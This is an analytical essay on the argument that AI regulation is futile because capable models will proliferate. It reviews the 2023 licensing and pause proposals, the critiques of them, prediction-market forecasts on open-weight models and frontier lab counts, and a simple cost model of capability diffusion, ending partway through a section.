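# The proliferation objection to AI regulation, and how its predictions have fared since 2023

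## What the objection says and which proposals it was aimed at

The proliferation objection is an argument against regulating powerful AI models. Its proponents argue that capable models will soon spread to more companies, governments and individuals than any authority can police, so rules on building or releasing them are futile. The argument took its present form in mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its first proponents were responding to specific proposals for pauses, licences and inspections.

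In this debate, a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer's computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text, code or images well. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer pays for training once, and each later use of the model costs very little by comparison.

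Once training ends, the weights are a file. If the developer publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone can download, run and modify it. If the developer keeps the file and offers access only through its own service or licensed hosts, the model is *closed*, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. A *frontier* model is one whose general capability is at or very near the highest of any model released by that time. A *compute threshold* is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, while a relative one moves with the largest training run.

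### The proposals of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarking to help trace leaked models.

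Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different proposal to the US Senate on 16 May. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposes a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman answered that an amount of compute would be the easiest definition, though the number would have to change as people found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a list of capabilities, and offhand he named two, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create novel biological agents. Open-source projects, startups and individual researchers working below the threshold would not need a licence. In his written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) added that policymakers would have to consider how to make licensing work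 globally.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international part of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above a threshold of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of people building it is growing rapidly, and that even surveillance might not work. Objectors would soon make the same point against their proposal, but OpenAI took it as a reason against a ban and still asked for inspection of projects above the threshold.

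The most detailed proposal came in July, from 24 authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and for a means of enforcement. The strictest version would require a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. (They used "frontier" for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, which is narrower than the usage here.) They thought licensing might be excessive for the systems of 2023 and reserved it for activities that could cause large-scale harm. They mentioned 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, as a possible threshold for regulation, without quite recommending it.

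*Frontier AI Regulation* had already listed proliferation as one of three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate, along with dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted and safeguards that users get around. It says a capability can spread in three ways. A developer may publish the weights, someone may steal them, or a rival may reproduce the result, which the paper says commonly took one to two years. Its most striking example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

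Anderljung and colleagues concluded from all this that regulation should begin during development. Rules that begin at release come too late if a model is stolen before then, whereas a development licence could require proper security from the outset. They acknowledged that their scheme partly assumed that highly capable models would continue to need large amounts of resources. If millions of actors became able to build such models, they wrote, it might be better to regulate how people use them and to defend against dangerous uses. Their disagreement with their critics was therefore largely about whether building these models would continue to take so many resources.

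Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, but at a Senate appearance in May 2025 he urged the country to keep doing what had worked for so long (Fortune, 2025).

### The argument, premise by premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, gave the objection its fullest early statement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, had the pause letter and OpenAI's licensing idea in view. Set out in order, the reasoning has four premises:

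1. The cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.
2. Know-how and weights circulate freely, and nobody can recall them.
3. Soon, therefore, too many actors will be able to build or run such models for any authority to police.
4. A rule that misses some capable actors achieves little.

Narayanan and Kapoor began with enforcement. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing requirement and train anyway, so a government needs a way to find unlicensed training. One suggestion was to make data centres report any customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing power. But as chips and algorithms improve, the same capability needs less hardware, so the reporting threshold has to fall and the surveillance has to cover more customers in more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor supported this with cost figures for image classifiers and for Falcon, then one of the most capable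 open-source language models. On know-how, they pointed out that several organisations were already publishing their entire code and training methods.

They granted that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but said it would at most "buy a few years of time", since costs would keep falling until too many actors could afford such models for regulators to police them all. This concession weakens the claim in the essay's title that licensing is infeasible, because it allows that a threshold might work for a while. How much those years are worth depends on how people use them.

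The cost premise also applies only to a given capability. Even if matching GPT-4 gets cheaper every year, the next record-breaking model may not be cheap, and the 2023 proposals were mostly about the next record-breaking model. A regulator with a relative threshold would always be dealing with the largest training runs of the day, and cheaper copies of older capabilities would not by themselves add developers to its watch list. It would miss those copies, which matters a great deal if the older capability was already dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in absolute thresholds. The same number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year, so dangerous models can eventually appear below the threshold. They suggested a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve. This would keep the threshold matched to capability but bring more and more developers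 under it, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The premise about circulation covers both copying a particular model file and independent reproduction, where a second team trains its own model to the same standard. *AI governance challenges part 3*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses "proliferation" in the first sense, defining it as rapid spread through free access, leaks or theft. It notes that this spread is irreversible because anyone can store copies offline. Security rules can slow copying but not reproduction, which depends on talent, data and chips.

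The phrase "build or run" is similarly ambiguous. Far more people can run a model than can train one, and Anderljung and colleagues stressed that this makes the pool of possible misusers much larger than that of possible makers. They also noted that frontier models seldom ran on consumer hardware and usually needed cloud computers. A regulator therefore has two groups to consider, whose sizes may differ by several orders of magnitude, and the objection is much more plausible for the people who can run a model.

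The 2023 essays offer the least argument for the claim that a leaky rule achieves little, and it is probably the weakest part of the objection. If *n* actors beyond the regulator's reach hold a dangerous model, and each has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a rule that cuts *n* from 1,000 to 500 lowers the yearly risk only from 99.996% to 99.3%. If *p* is 0.01%, the same cut nearly halves the risk, from about 9.5% to about 4.9%.

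So the premise depends on *np*. Only near-total coverage helps when *np* is well above one, but when it is well below one, halving the number of actors roughly halves the danger. Real actors are neither independent nor alike, but a model that accounted for this would still not support the general claim that partial coverage is worthless. For harms that add up user by user, such as fraud, the claim is wrong, provided that fewer capable users means less fraud. The claim also does not apply to accidents at the frontier, which were among the worries of Anderljung and colleagues. If a new model is dangerous mainly at first, while its developer is still finding out what it can do, then the few developers who build such models first are the ones who matter.

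### Howard's version

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a different argument from the same premises. His essay, dated 10 July 2023, grew out of a critical review of a pre-release version of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote that paper, helped to sharpen the critique.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes roughly the following argument. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to ensure the public cannot misuse the model is to withhold its weights and offer a restricted service instead. But whoever holds the full model has far more power than someone who can only use the service. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, everyone who cares about money or power will want the full model. Rich companies and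 governments will train their own, at a cost Howard put at around $100 million, and others will get one by bribery, blackmail or theft. Regulation would then leave large firms, states and criminals with the technology and law-abiding citizens without it.

Howard also thought limits on training compute were unenforceable. The chips that train models are the same ones that run computer games, and he said that in 2023 gamers owned more of that capacity than AI developers did. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they had for the Folding@home and SETI@home science projects. To prevent that, a government would have to monitor personal computers.

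This part of the essay is speculative. Howard conceded that such a large campaign would be difficult to organise, and training a frontier model on pooled home computers would be much harder than running protein simulations on them. But the argument about power does not depend on gamers pooling their computers. It assumes only that a few determined actors can get a full model while ordinary people cannot, which is a much weaker assumption than "everyone will have it".

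Howard proposed regulating uses by holding people liable for harm, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hardening targets such as DNA printers. Others reached the same conclusion without mentioning proliferation. François Chollet, an AI researcher, called caps on model size "pointless" in a remark that Willison (2023) reproduced, comparing them to caps on databases or on the number of transistors in electronics. Chollet objects that a cap regulates the wrong thing. That objection would hold even if only one company could train a large model, so evidence about how fast models spread cannot settle it.

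### Four claims that go by the same name

In conversation the objection often slides between four claims, and they need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that "everyone will have it." For this to be true, training AI models, or at least running them, must become cheap enough for ordinary firms and private individuals to do on hardware nobody monitors. The relevant evidence is how much a given level of capability costs, what hardware a model needs, and how many independent developers there are.

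"Foreign states will have it" assumes much less. It could be true even if models stayed ruinously expensive, because a rival government can afford what a private person cannot. It depends on how good foreign developers are, whether they rely on chips or cloud services from countries that regulate, and whether their governments would join an agreement. OpenAI proposed an international authority to address this worry. Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction more about diplomacy than technology when they doubted this would work, since enforcement would take "an unprecedented level of international cooperation".

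The claim that nobody can recall leaked or published weights is hard to dispute. However few developers there are, a single publication or theft is enough to put a model's weights beyond recall. The open questions are how long after a closed model appears the weights of a comparable one become available, how well developers guard their weights, and whether the safeguards inside a published model survive modification. But the claim is an odd argument against regulation, since the Centre for Future Generations and Anderljung and colleagues both start from irreversibility and infer that rules must apply before release. The claim does count against rules that come late, and against national rules when a developer in another country is free to publish.

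"Rules only delay" is the most modest of the four claims, and nearly everyone in the debate accepts some form of it. Testing it requires evidence of how long the delay lasted and what defenders did with the time. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved towards this position. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes resilience, meaning defences spread through society, the main approach to catastrophic risk. Their 2026 follow-up for the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes nonproliferation as "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. This is a milder criticism than calling nonproliferation infeasible, because a brittle policy still works until its chokepoint fails.

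### Can a futile rule also entrench incumbents?

Both 2023 essays also object that licensing would concentrate the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that a few licensed companies would supply the models behind thousands of applications. One security flaw would then affect all of those applications, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy and over what speech is acceptable.

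Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, observed in *AI #16* (2023) that people tend to make both accusations, although it is very hard for both to be true: "either you are stifling the competition or you're not". If anyone can ignore the licence and build a model anyway, the licensed companies have gained no protection. Mowshowitz did allow for one bad outcome in between, where the rule harms other efforts but not by enough to make anyone safer.

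That outcome is more or less what the objectors expect, because "the competition" includes two groups. Law-abiding entrants, such as startups, universities and open-source projects with a legal address, would have to comply or give up, while criminals, thieves and foreign governments would do neither. A licence could then shelter incumbents from the first group while barely hindering the second, and both accusations would be true. A commenter on the same newsletter compared this with American controls on opiates, which reduced legal supply and pushed many users to buy illegally. Howard's society of haves and have-nots has the same structure.

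Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, took a precedent from the commission's own licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, the commercial licences created quasi-monopolies, and "pirate" stations broadcast anyway, one of them from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expected open-source models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. But licensing also kept unlicensed broadcasting small. Pirate stations have less power and reach than licensed ones, as Wheeler says, and the commission finds them and shuts them down. Inspectors can trace a pirate station's signal, though, whereas a copied model running on a private machine emits nothing comparable.

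The two accusations can be reconciled, then, but only by assuming that the actors beyond the law do not depend on the ones within it. In 2023 they often did, since the most widely circulated weights came from Meta, a large American company with a great deal to lose. A licensing rule that stopped Meta from sharing LLaMA would have protected OpenAI from a competitor, but it would also have cut off part of the supply to everyone who downloaded the leaked copy. The more effectively a rule binds law-abiding developers, the less there is for others to copy, unless someone abroad fills the gap. The accusations are therefore easier to reconcile when the worry is foreign states than when it is that everyone will have the technology.

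The claims can also be compatible if they apply at different times. A licence could keep newcomers out of the frontier market this year even though the capability it covers will be widely available in three years, when the licensed firms will have moved on to something better. But anyone who argues this concedes that the rule has a real effect for a while.

The entrenchment charge can also be made on its own. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that incumbents who help design the rules benefit from raising their rivals' costs, without claiming that the rules would be unenforceable. Anderljung and colleagues themselves listed centralisation of power and regulatory capture among the risks of their scheme. Those risks seem real, and they are greatest if the licences work.

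### What would count as evidence

The claim that a given capability keeps getting cheaper is supported if developers reach the same score on a stable set of tests with less compute and money each year. It would be weaker if those amounts stopped falling, or if the cheap models did well on familiar tests but badly on new ones. A rising price for the very best model doesn't contradict the claim, but it does limit what the claim can prove about rules for frontier models.

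The main test of free circulation is how long a downloadable model takes to match a closed one. Short intervals, successful thefts and easily removed safeguards all support the objection. It would be weaker if the intervals grew, or if leading developers stopped publishing their weights and methods and managed to keep them secret.

Counting developers is a better test of the claim that there will be too many actors to police than counting models, because a thousand modified versions of one company's published weights still trace back to one company. Dozens of independent developers near the frontier, spread over many jurisdictions and training on untracked hardware, would support the claim. A short list of developers who buy or rent computing power from an equally short list of suppliers would be evidence against it, at least for building models, though the actors who run models would have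 to be counted separately.

The claim that a leaky rule achieves little is the hardest to test, because it depends on harms that did or did not happen. A serious attack with an uncontrolled model, soon after regulated developers had withheld the same capability, would be strong evidence for the objection. It would be evidence against the objection if only regulated developers had a dangerous capability for a time, and defenders used that time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

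## What was forecast in 2023

Most people who predicted in 2023 that AI models would spread beyond anyone's control wrote essays and memos that gave few dates and almost no probabilities. Users of two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave both. Metaculus users submit probabilities or numerical ranges, which the site combines into a community forecast. Manifold users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

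### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document that someone had shared on a public Discord server. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that they had verified the document but disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer who had circulated it internally in early April.

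Sernau thought neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors away, against the hobbyists and academics who were adapting LLaMA. The weights of LLaMA, a Meta model, had leaked a month earlier. He wrote that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless the company changed its stance on open source.

His evidence was a timeline of that month. By mid-March people were running LLaMA very slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and retraining it within hours on a single gaming graphics card. A group from several universities then released Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA that cost $300 to train. In early April researchers at Berkeley released Koala, which cost $100. When they asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

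Much of this depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model for a particular purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a *d* × *d* table of weights. LoRA keeps the table fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of a *d* × *r* table and an *r* × *d* table, with *r* much smaller than *d*. This reduces the numbers to learn from *d*² to 2*dr*, or from 16.8 million to about 66,000 when *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8. The corrections are small files, so people could share them separately from Meta's weights and apply one on top of another.

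But the $100 and $300 covered only the cost of adapting a model that Meta had already paid to train, and without the leak there would have been nothing to adapt. Sernau knew this and called Meta the one clear winner. He also thought the dependence was ending, because the chip company Cerebras had just trained a family of open models from scratch. But those models copied the design of GPT-3, which was two generations behind the OpenAI model Google was competing with. Some of the quality comparisons were also weak. The Vicuna team had used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method Sernau himself described as suspect.

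Two of his claims are definite enough to check: that open models would overtake the best closed ones, and that developers who make quick improvements to small models would, in the long run, outdo those who train giant ones. "Giant models are slowing us down," he wrote. If he was right, the best models of the following years should have come from modest training runs.

His commercial prediction is harder to test. He wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model once free alternatives were "comparable in quality". If customers kept paying, a defender of the prediction could always say that the free models were not yet comparable.

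### Falcon and the price of GPT-4

Narayanan and Kapoor based their cost argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on two figures. They wrote that an image classifier of a given accuracy had become 44 times cheaper to train between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, an open language model, had cost less than $1 million.

The Falcon estimate is easy to reproduce. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. Amazon's cloud service charged between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour per chip, so renting them would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at list prices. To stay under $1 million, a developer would have to pay less than $1.81 an hour. That seems reasonable for a bulk buyer, as Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

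However, Falcon took much less compute to train than GPT-4. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual training precision. Even if every chip had run at that rate for the full 60 days, the total would have been 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/34 of the estimate for GPT-4. So the Falcon figure shows that a small team could afford to train a good language model in 2023, but it is little evidence of who could afford to train GPT-4.

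That part of the argument depends on the image classifiers. A 44-fold fall over seven years is a factor of about 1.7 each year. Suppose a GPT-4-level model cost $100 million in 2023, which was Howard's figure. If language models followed the same curve, the cost would be about $20 million after three years and would not fall to $1 million until late 2031. Many more companies can afford $20 million than $100 million, but still few enough for an authority to keep track of them.

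For licensing to gain only "a few years of time", then, language models had to get cheaper considerably faster than image classifiers had, and they may well have done so. Checking Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast requires knowing how much the cost of GPT-4-level training fell each year and how many independent developers had reached that level by 2026.

In the same essay, they predicted that even as models spread, a few large companies would take most of the profit, through their own apps, paid access to models or, in Nvidia's case, chips. A concentrated industry therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence against their forecast of proliferation.

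Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a broader prediction in *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023. He argued that useful technologies nearly always become cheaper and spread, and that AI would therefore be extremely hard to contain, though he thought governments had to try. This matches the first half of the proliferation objection, but Suleyman set no date by which the prediction could be checked.

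### When would an open model match GPT-4?

From 28 September 2023, forecasters on Metaculus considered a more precise version of the question, namely whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025 (Metaculus, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable*, 2023). The question resolved Yes. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the capability lag for that level was under 22 months.

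The final community forecast, from 107 forecasters, was 99%. This is no evidence of foresight, because by the end of 2024 they could look at the models that had already been released.

Two weeks after that question opened, three other users, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), posed a harder one. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* asked whether an open model would be at the frontier on that date in each of several years. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the question for 2026 before the date arrived, so it supports neither side.

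The two questions differ in what open models have to match. The question about GPT-4 was whether they would reach the level of the best closed model in March 2023, which is fixed. As long as open models improve at all, they will probably pass that level eventually, and the uncertainty is mainly about when. The frontier question is whether open models will match the best closed model of the same date, or come slightly below it, and they could improve forever without doing so. The proliferation objection requires only that open models eventually match closed models' capabilities that are already dangerous, whereas Sernau's argument required them to catch up with the frontier as it moved.

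A Yes on the moving version is therefore more surprising, but it does not mean that an open model led the field on 1 January 2025. "Frontier" also includes models within some range below the leader, and widening that range makes it much easier for a model to qualify.

Manifold's users disagreed about what fixed standard an open model had to meet. The market *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* required an open model to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three general benchmarks that were reasonably standard at the time, and its creator warned that the standard for "better" was changing. Late in the market's life, traders gave the second half of 2024 an 88% chance, though one objected that several open models were already better than the GPT-4 of March 2023. Traders in related Manifold markets put the chance of an equally good open model at 12% by June 2024 and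 83% by the end of that year.

The result of Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* depended on a single test. An open model had to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which one AI model judges the answers of others. OpenAI kept releasing new versions under the GPT-4 name, so traders asked which version counted and whether GPT-4o was one of them. The creator of another Manifold market chose the November 2023 version and required a win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be set later.

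Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* had the best-designed rule. It used a long multiple-choice exam as the measure and counted a model as open if people outside the developer could get the weights, which is the right definition for the proliferation objection. Research-only releases and stolen files both qualified, because the question's creator cared about malicious use, not licences.

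### How many frontier labs?

The objection's third premise is about the number of actors rather than a capability such as matching GPT-4. On 17 May 2023, the day after Altman's Senate hearing, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) addressed this premise directly in a Metaculus question, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*

Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of a companion question, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs as of 28 April 2023. A lab's place on the list depended on its training compute. Meta, Amazon, the Russian search company Yandex and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, would have qualified if they had used roughly ten times more.

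In December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus was 5.18 labs, with half of the probability between 3.77 and 7.01. The 27 forecasters put the chance of more than 25 labs at 0.2%. The median rose to 5.28 in mid-2025 (Metaculus, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, 2023) and to 5.56 that September. By late 2025, 67 people had made forecasts and the median was 6, with half of the probability between 4.64 and 8.06. The equivalent market on Manifold was at 6.5 in mid-December.

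None of these figures is the forecast from May 2023. Metaculus had set 19 May 2023, two days after the question opened, as the time for scoring early forecasts, and a median from December 2024 can't replace the one from that day. Six was the forecasters' estimate shortly before the question closed on 31 December 2025, not an official result. Still, people considering this definition in late 2024 expected one or two more labs than there had been in April 2023, and almost none of them expected dozens.

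How much this counts against the objection depends on the definition. Suppose a lab qualifies if the compute used in its largest training run is within *k* orders of magnitude of the most anyone has used. The threshold then rises as the largest run grows. If *k* is 1, a lab that has trained a model with GPT-4's compute no longer qualifies once somebody trains one with more than ten times as much. The count could be six even if a hundred labs had matched GPT-4, so a small count is evidence only about who can build the newest models.

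The choice of *k* matters nearly as much. *AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023) defines "leading lab" with *k* = 2 and a limit of two years since the training run. Measured against GPT-4, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon's developers would have met it if their chips had run at just over a third of their top speed. With *k* = 1, they would have fallen well short even at top speed.

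Other Metaculus users asked where the frontier labs would be. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened on 2 May 2023 and resolved Yes on 6 September, with the community forecast at 85%. The country was presumably not China, because a separate question on China stayed open until 28 May 2024. That question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was asked on 30 May 2023 and also resolved Yes, with a final forecast of 83%.

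These two results support the claim that foreign states will have frontier models, and both came early in the period the forecasters had allowed. In a third question, opened on 19 June, Metaculus (2023) asked forecasters how many months after a Western developer a Chinese one would train a model with 10^26 FLOP. When forecasting closed in January 2025, the median was 11.6 months, with the middle half of forecasts between 6.6 and 16.1, though only 14 people had taken part. In 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* gave an 82% chance that a run would pass this much lower level before 2027.

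### Forecasts of a small and expensive frontier

The licensing proposals depended on a forecast too, namely that highly capable models would go on needing large amounts of resources.

Forecasters who estimated the cost of the largest training runs expected it to rise steeply. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for one year was $128 million, and the actual figure was $178 million. The medians for three later years were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The question capped answers at $1 billion, so some forecasters probably expected higher figures than they could enter.

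At those prices, only very large companies, well-funded startups and governments can compete to build the most capable models. That would keep frontier developers few, as the lab-count forecasters also expected. Of the objectors discussed here, only Sernau made a prediction that rising frontier costs would really contradict, because he thought building giant models was a mistake.

A small number of frontier labs might also find it easier to restrain themselves, but forecasters did not expect them to. Metaculus users gave a 10% chance in mid-2025 that three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026, and a 0.5% chance towards the end of the year.

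### Difficulties in scoring them

Many predictions from 2023 are too vague to be judged right or wrong. Some use the word "eventually", which sets no deadline. Others set a deadline but leave unclear what has to happen by then. For example, *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a blog post against Altman's proposal that cites the Google memo, includes the prediction that "pretty much all software" would be "LLM assisted" within 24 months. "LLM assisted" could describe a program written by a language model, or one whose programmer once asked a chatbot about an error message.

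Checking such a forecast requires choosing a measure that its writer didn't specify, and critics can choose a stricter one than supporters would. The fairest measure is probably the one the writer's argument depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on many actors being able to afford a dangerous model, so a fair test of their forecast would count developers above a fixed level of capability, not labs near a moving frontier.

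The date of a probability matters as well. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0. Someone who gave a downloadable GPT-4-level model a 50% chance in September 2023 and 99% in December 2024 would score 0.25 on the first forecast and 0.0001 on the second. The second score is far better, but by then there was little left to predict. The 83% and 85% on foreign frontier labs are also closing figures, so they have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

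Questions that have already resolved are also biased towards Yes. A question such as "will this happen before 2026?" can resolve Yes in its first months, as the one on non-democracies did, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. Partly for this reason, anyone scoring the forecasts in mid-2024 would have found several confirmed predictions of spread and few refuted ones.

Choosing forecasts after the fact is a bigger problem with essays than with markets. People still quote the Google memo because it was dramatic and it leaked, but there must have been many duller memos in 2023 that predicted the opposite. Questions from 2023 can also be picked to support either side, since the GPT-4 question favors the objectors and the lab count goes against them. The table therefore includes claims from both sides, whether or not they have held up so far, along with the evidence that would settle each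 one.

| Claim in checkable form | Who made it, and how confidently | Formal result | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models overtake the best closed models | Sernau, in the memo that Patel and Ahmad published; no date or probability | None | Capability lag of the best open-weight model |
| Quick work on small models beats giant training runs | Sernau; "in the long run" | None | Training compute and cost of the best models each year |
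| GPT-4-level training becomes cheap enough for too many actors to police | Narayanan and Kapoor; within "a few years" | None | Yearly fall in cost at fixed capability; number of independent developers at that level |
| A rival needs one to two years to reproduce a frontier result | Anderljung and colleagues; "commonly" | None | Capability lag between developers |
| Anyone can download a model as capable as the original GPT-4 before 2025 | Metaculus; 99% at close | Yes | Size of the lag, and whether it grows or shrinks |
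| An open model is at the frontier on 1 January | RyanBeck and colleagues asked | 2024 No, 2025 Yes, 2026 annulled | Gap between open and closed models on the same tests |
| There are about five or six frontier labs at the end of 2025 | Metaculus; median 5.18 in December 2024, 6 in late 2025 | Due 31 December 2025 | Number of developers within a stated distance of the largest run |
| China has a frontier lab before 2026 | dschwarz and will_aldred asked; 83% at close | Yes, 28 May 2024 | Where near-frontier developers are, and whose chips they use |
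| A Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP follows the first Western one by about a year | Metaculus; median 11.6 months at close | Open when forecasting closed | Dates and sizes of the largest Chinese runs |
| The most expensive training run approaches $1 billion | Metaculus; medians of $379 million to about $1 billion | $178 million for an earlier year | Cost of the largest runs |

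## Why a given capability gets cheaper while the best models get dearer

The forecasts of cheap GPT-4-level training and of a $1 billion training run do not conflict, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability can fall while the largest training runs get more expensive.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained how one cause produces both trends. In their model, training converts money into performance in two steps. Chips turn an investment of *i* dollars into an amount of computation *H*(*i*), and algorithms turn that computation into performance *p*:

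*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Both *H* and *A* improve with time. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A developer with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier.

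Their illustration has three actors: a developer who spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the other two reach it, the developer has a more capable model. This simplified account assumes that nobody's spending changes, that everyone gets every improvement, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the richest developers raise their spending fastest and keep many improvements secret, which widens their lead. But published weights let other people use a model without training it.

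### When a follower arrives, and where the leader is by then

Adding growth rates turns the model into something one can calculate with. Suppose that each year algorithms need *a* times less compute for the same result, and a dollar buys *h* times more compute. A level of capability that costs *C* to reach today will cost, after *t* years,

*C* / (*ah*)^*t*

An actor with a constant budget *b* can afford it after

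*t* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*ah*) years.

If reaching GPT-4's level cost $100 million in 2023, Howard's figure, and if *a* is 3 and *h* is 1.5, an actor with $10 million could afford to reach that level after about a year and a half, and one with $1 million after three years.

Now let the leader's budget start at *B* and grow *s* times a year. A developer's *effective compute* is the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of the starting year. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *sah* each year and the follower's by *ah*, so after *t* years the ratio between them is

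(*B*/*b*) × *s*^*t*

Improvements in chips and algorithms, however fast, do not reduce the ratio between the leader and the follower as long as both get them. The ratio grows unless the follower, like the leader, multiplies its budget by *s* every year.

The lag in time behaves differently. If the follower's spending does keep pace, its capability lag is

*L* = ln(*B*/*b*) / ln(*sah*) years.

With a tenth of the leader's budget and *s* at 3.5, the follower lags by ten months. If *a* were 10 instead of 3, the lag would be seven months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the follower's lag on each capability, even though the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute. This supports the objection, because a shorter lag gives defenders less time.

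An actor whose budget never grows does worse. If *a* is 3 again, its lag grows by ln *s* / ln(*sah*), or about five and a half months, every year. It eventually reaches every milestone the frontier has passed, but with a longer delay each time.

A lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and left the leaders little room to improve. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model already gives an attacker all the help an attack requires, a better model at a rich company doesn't make the attacker's model any less dangerous. Pilz and colleagues thought the better model might still help defenders in cybersecurity, but were less hopeful about biotechnology.

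They also pointed out that some specialised models never needed much compute. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took. The rule that the biggest spenders reach a new capability first applies mainly to general-purpose models.

### How fast the frontier budget grows

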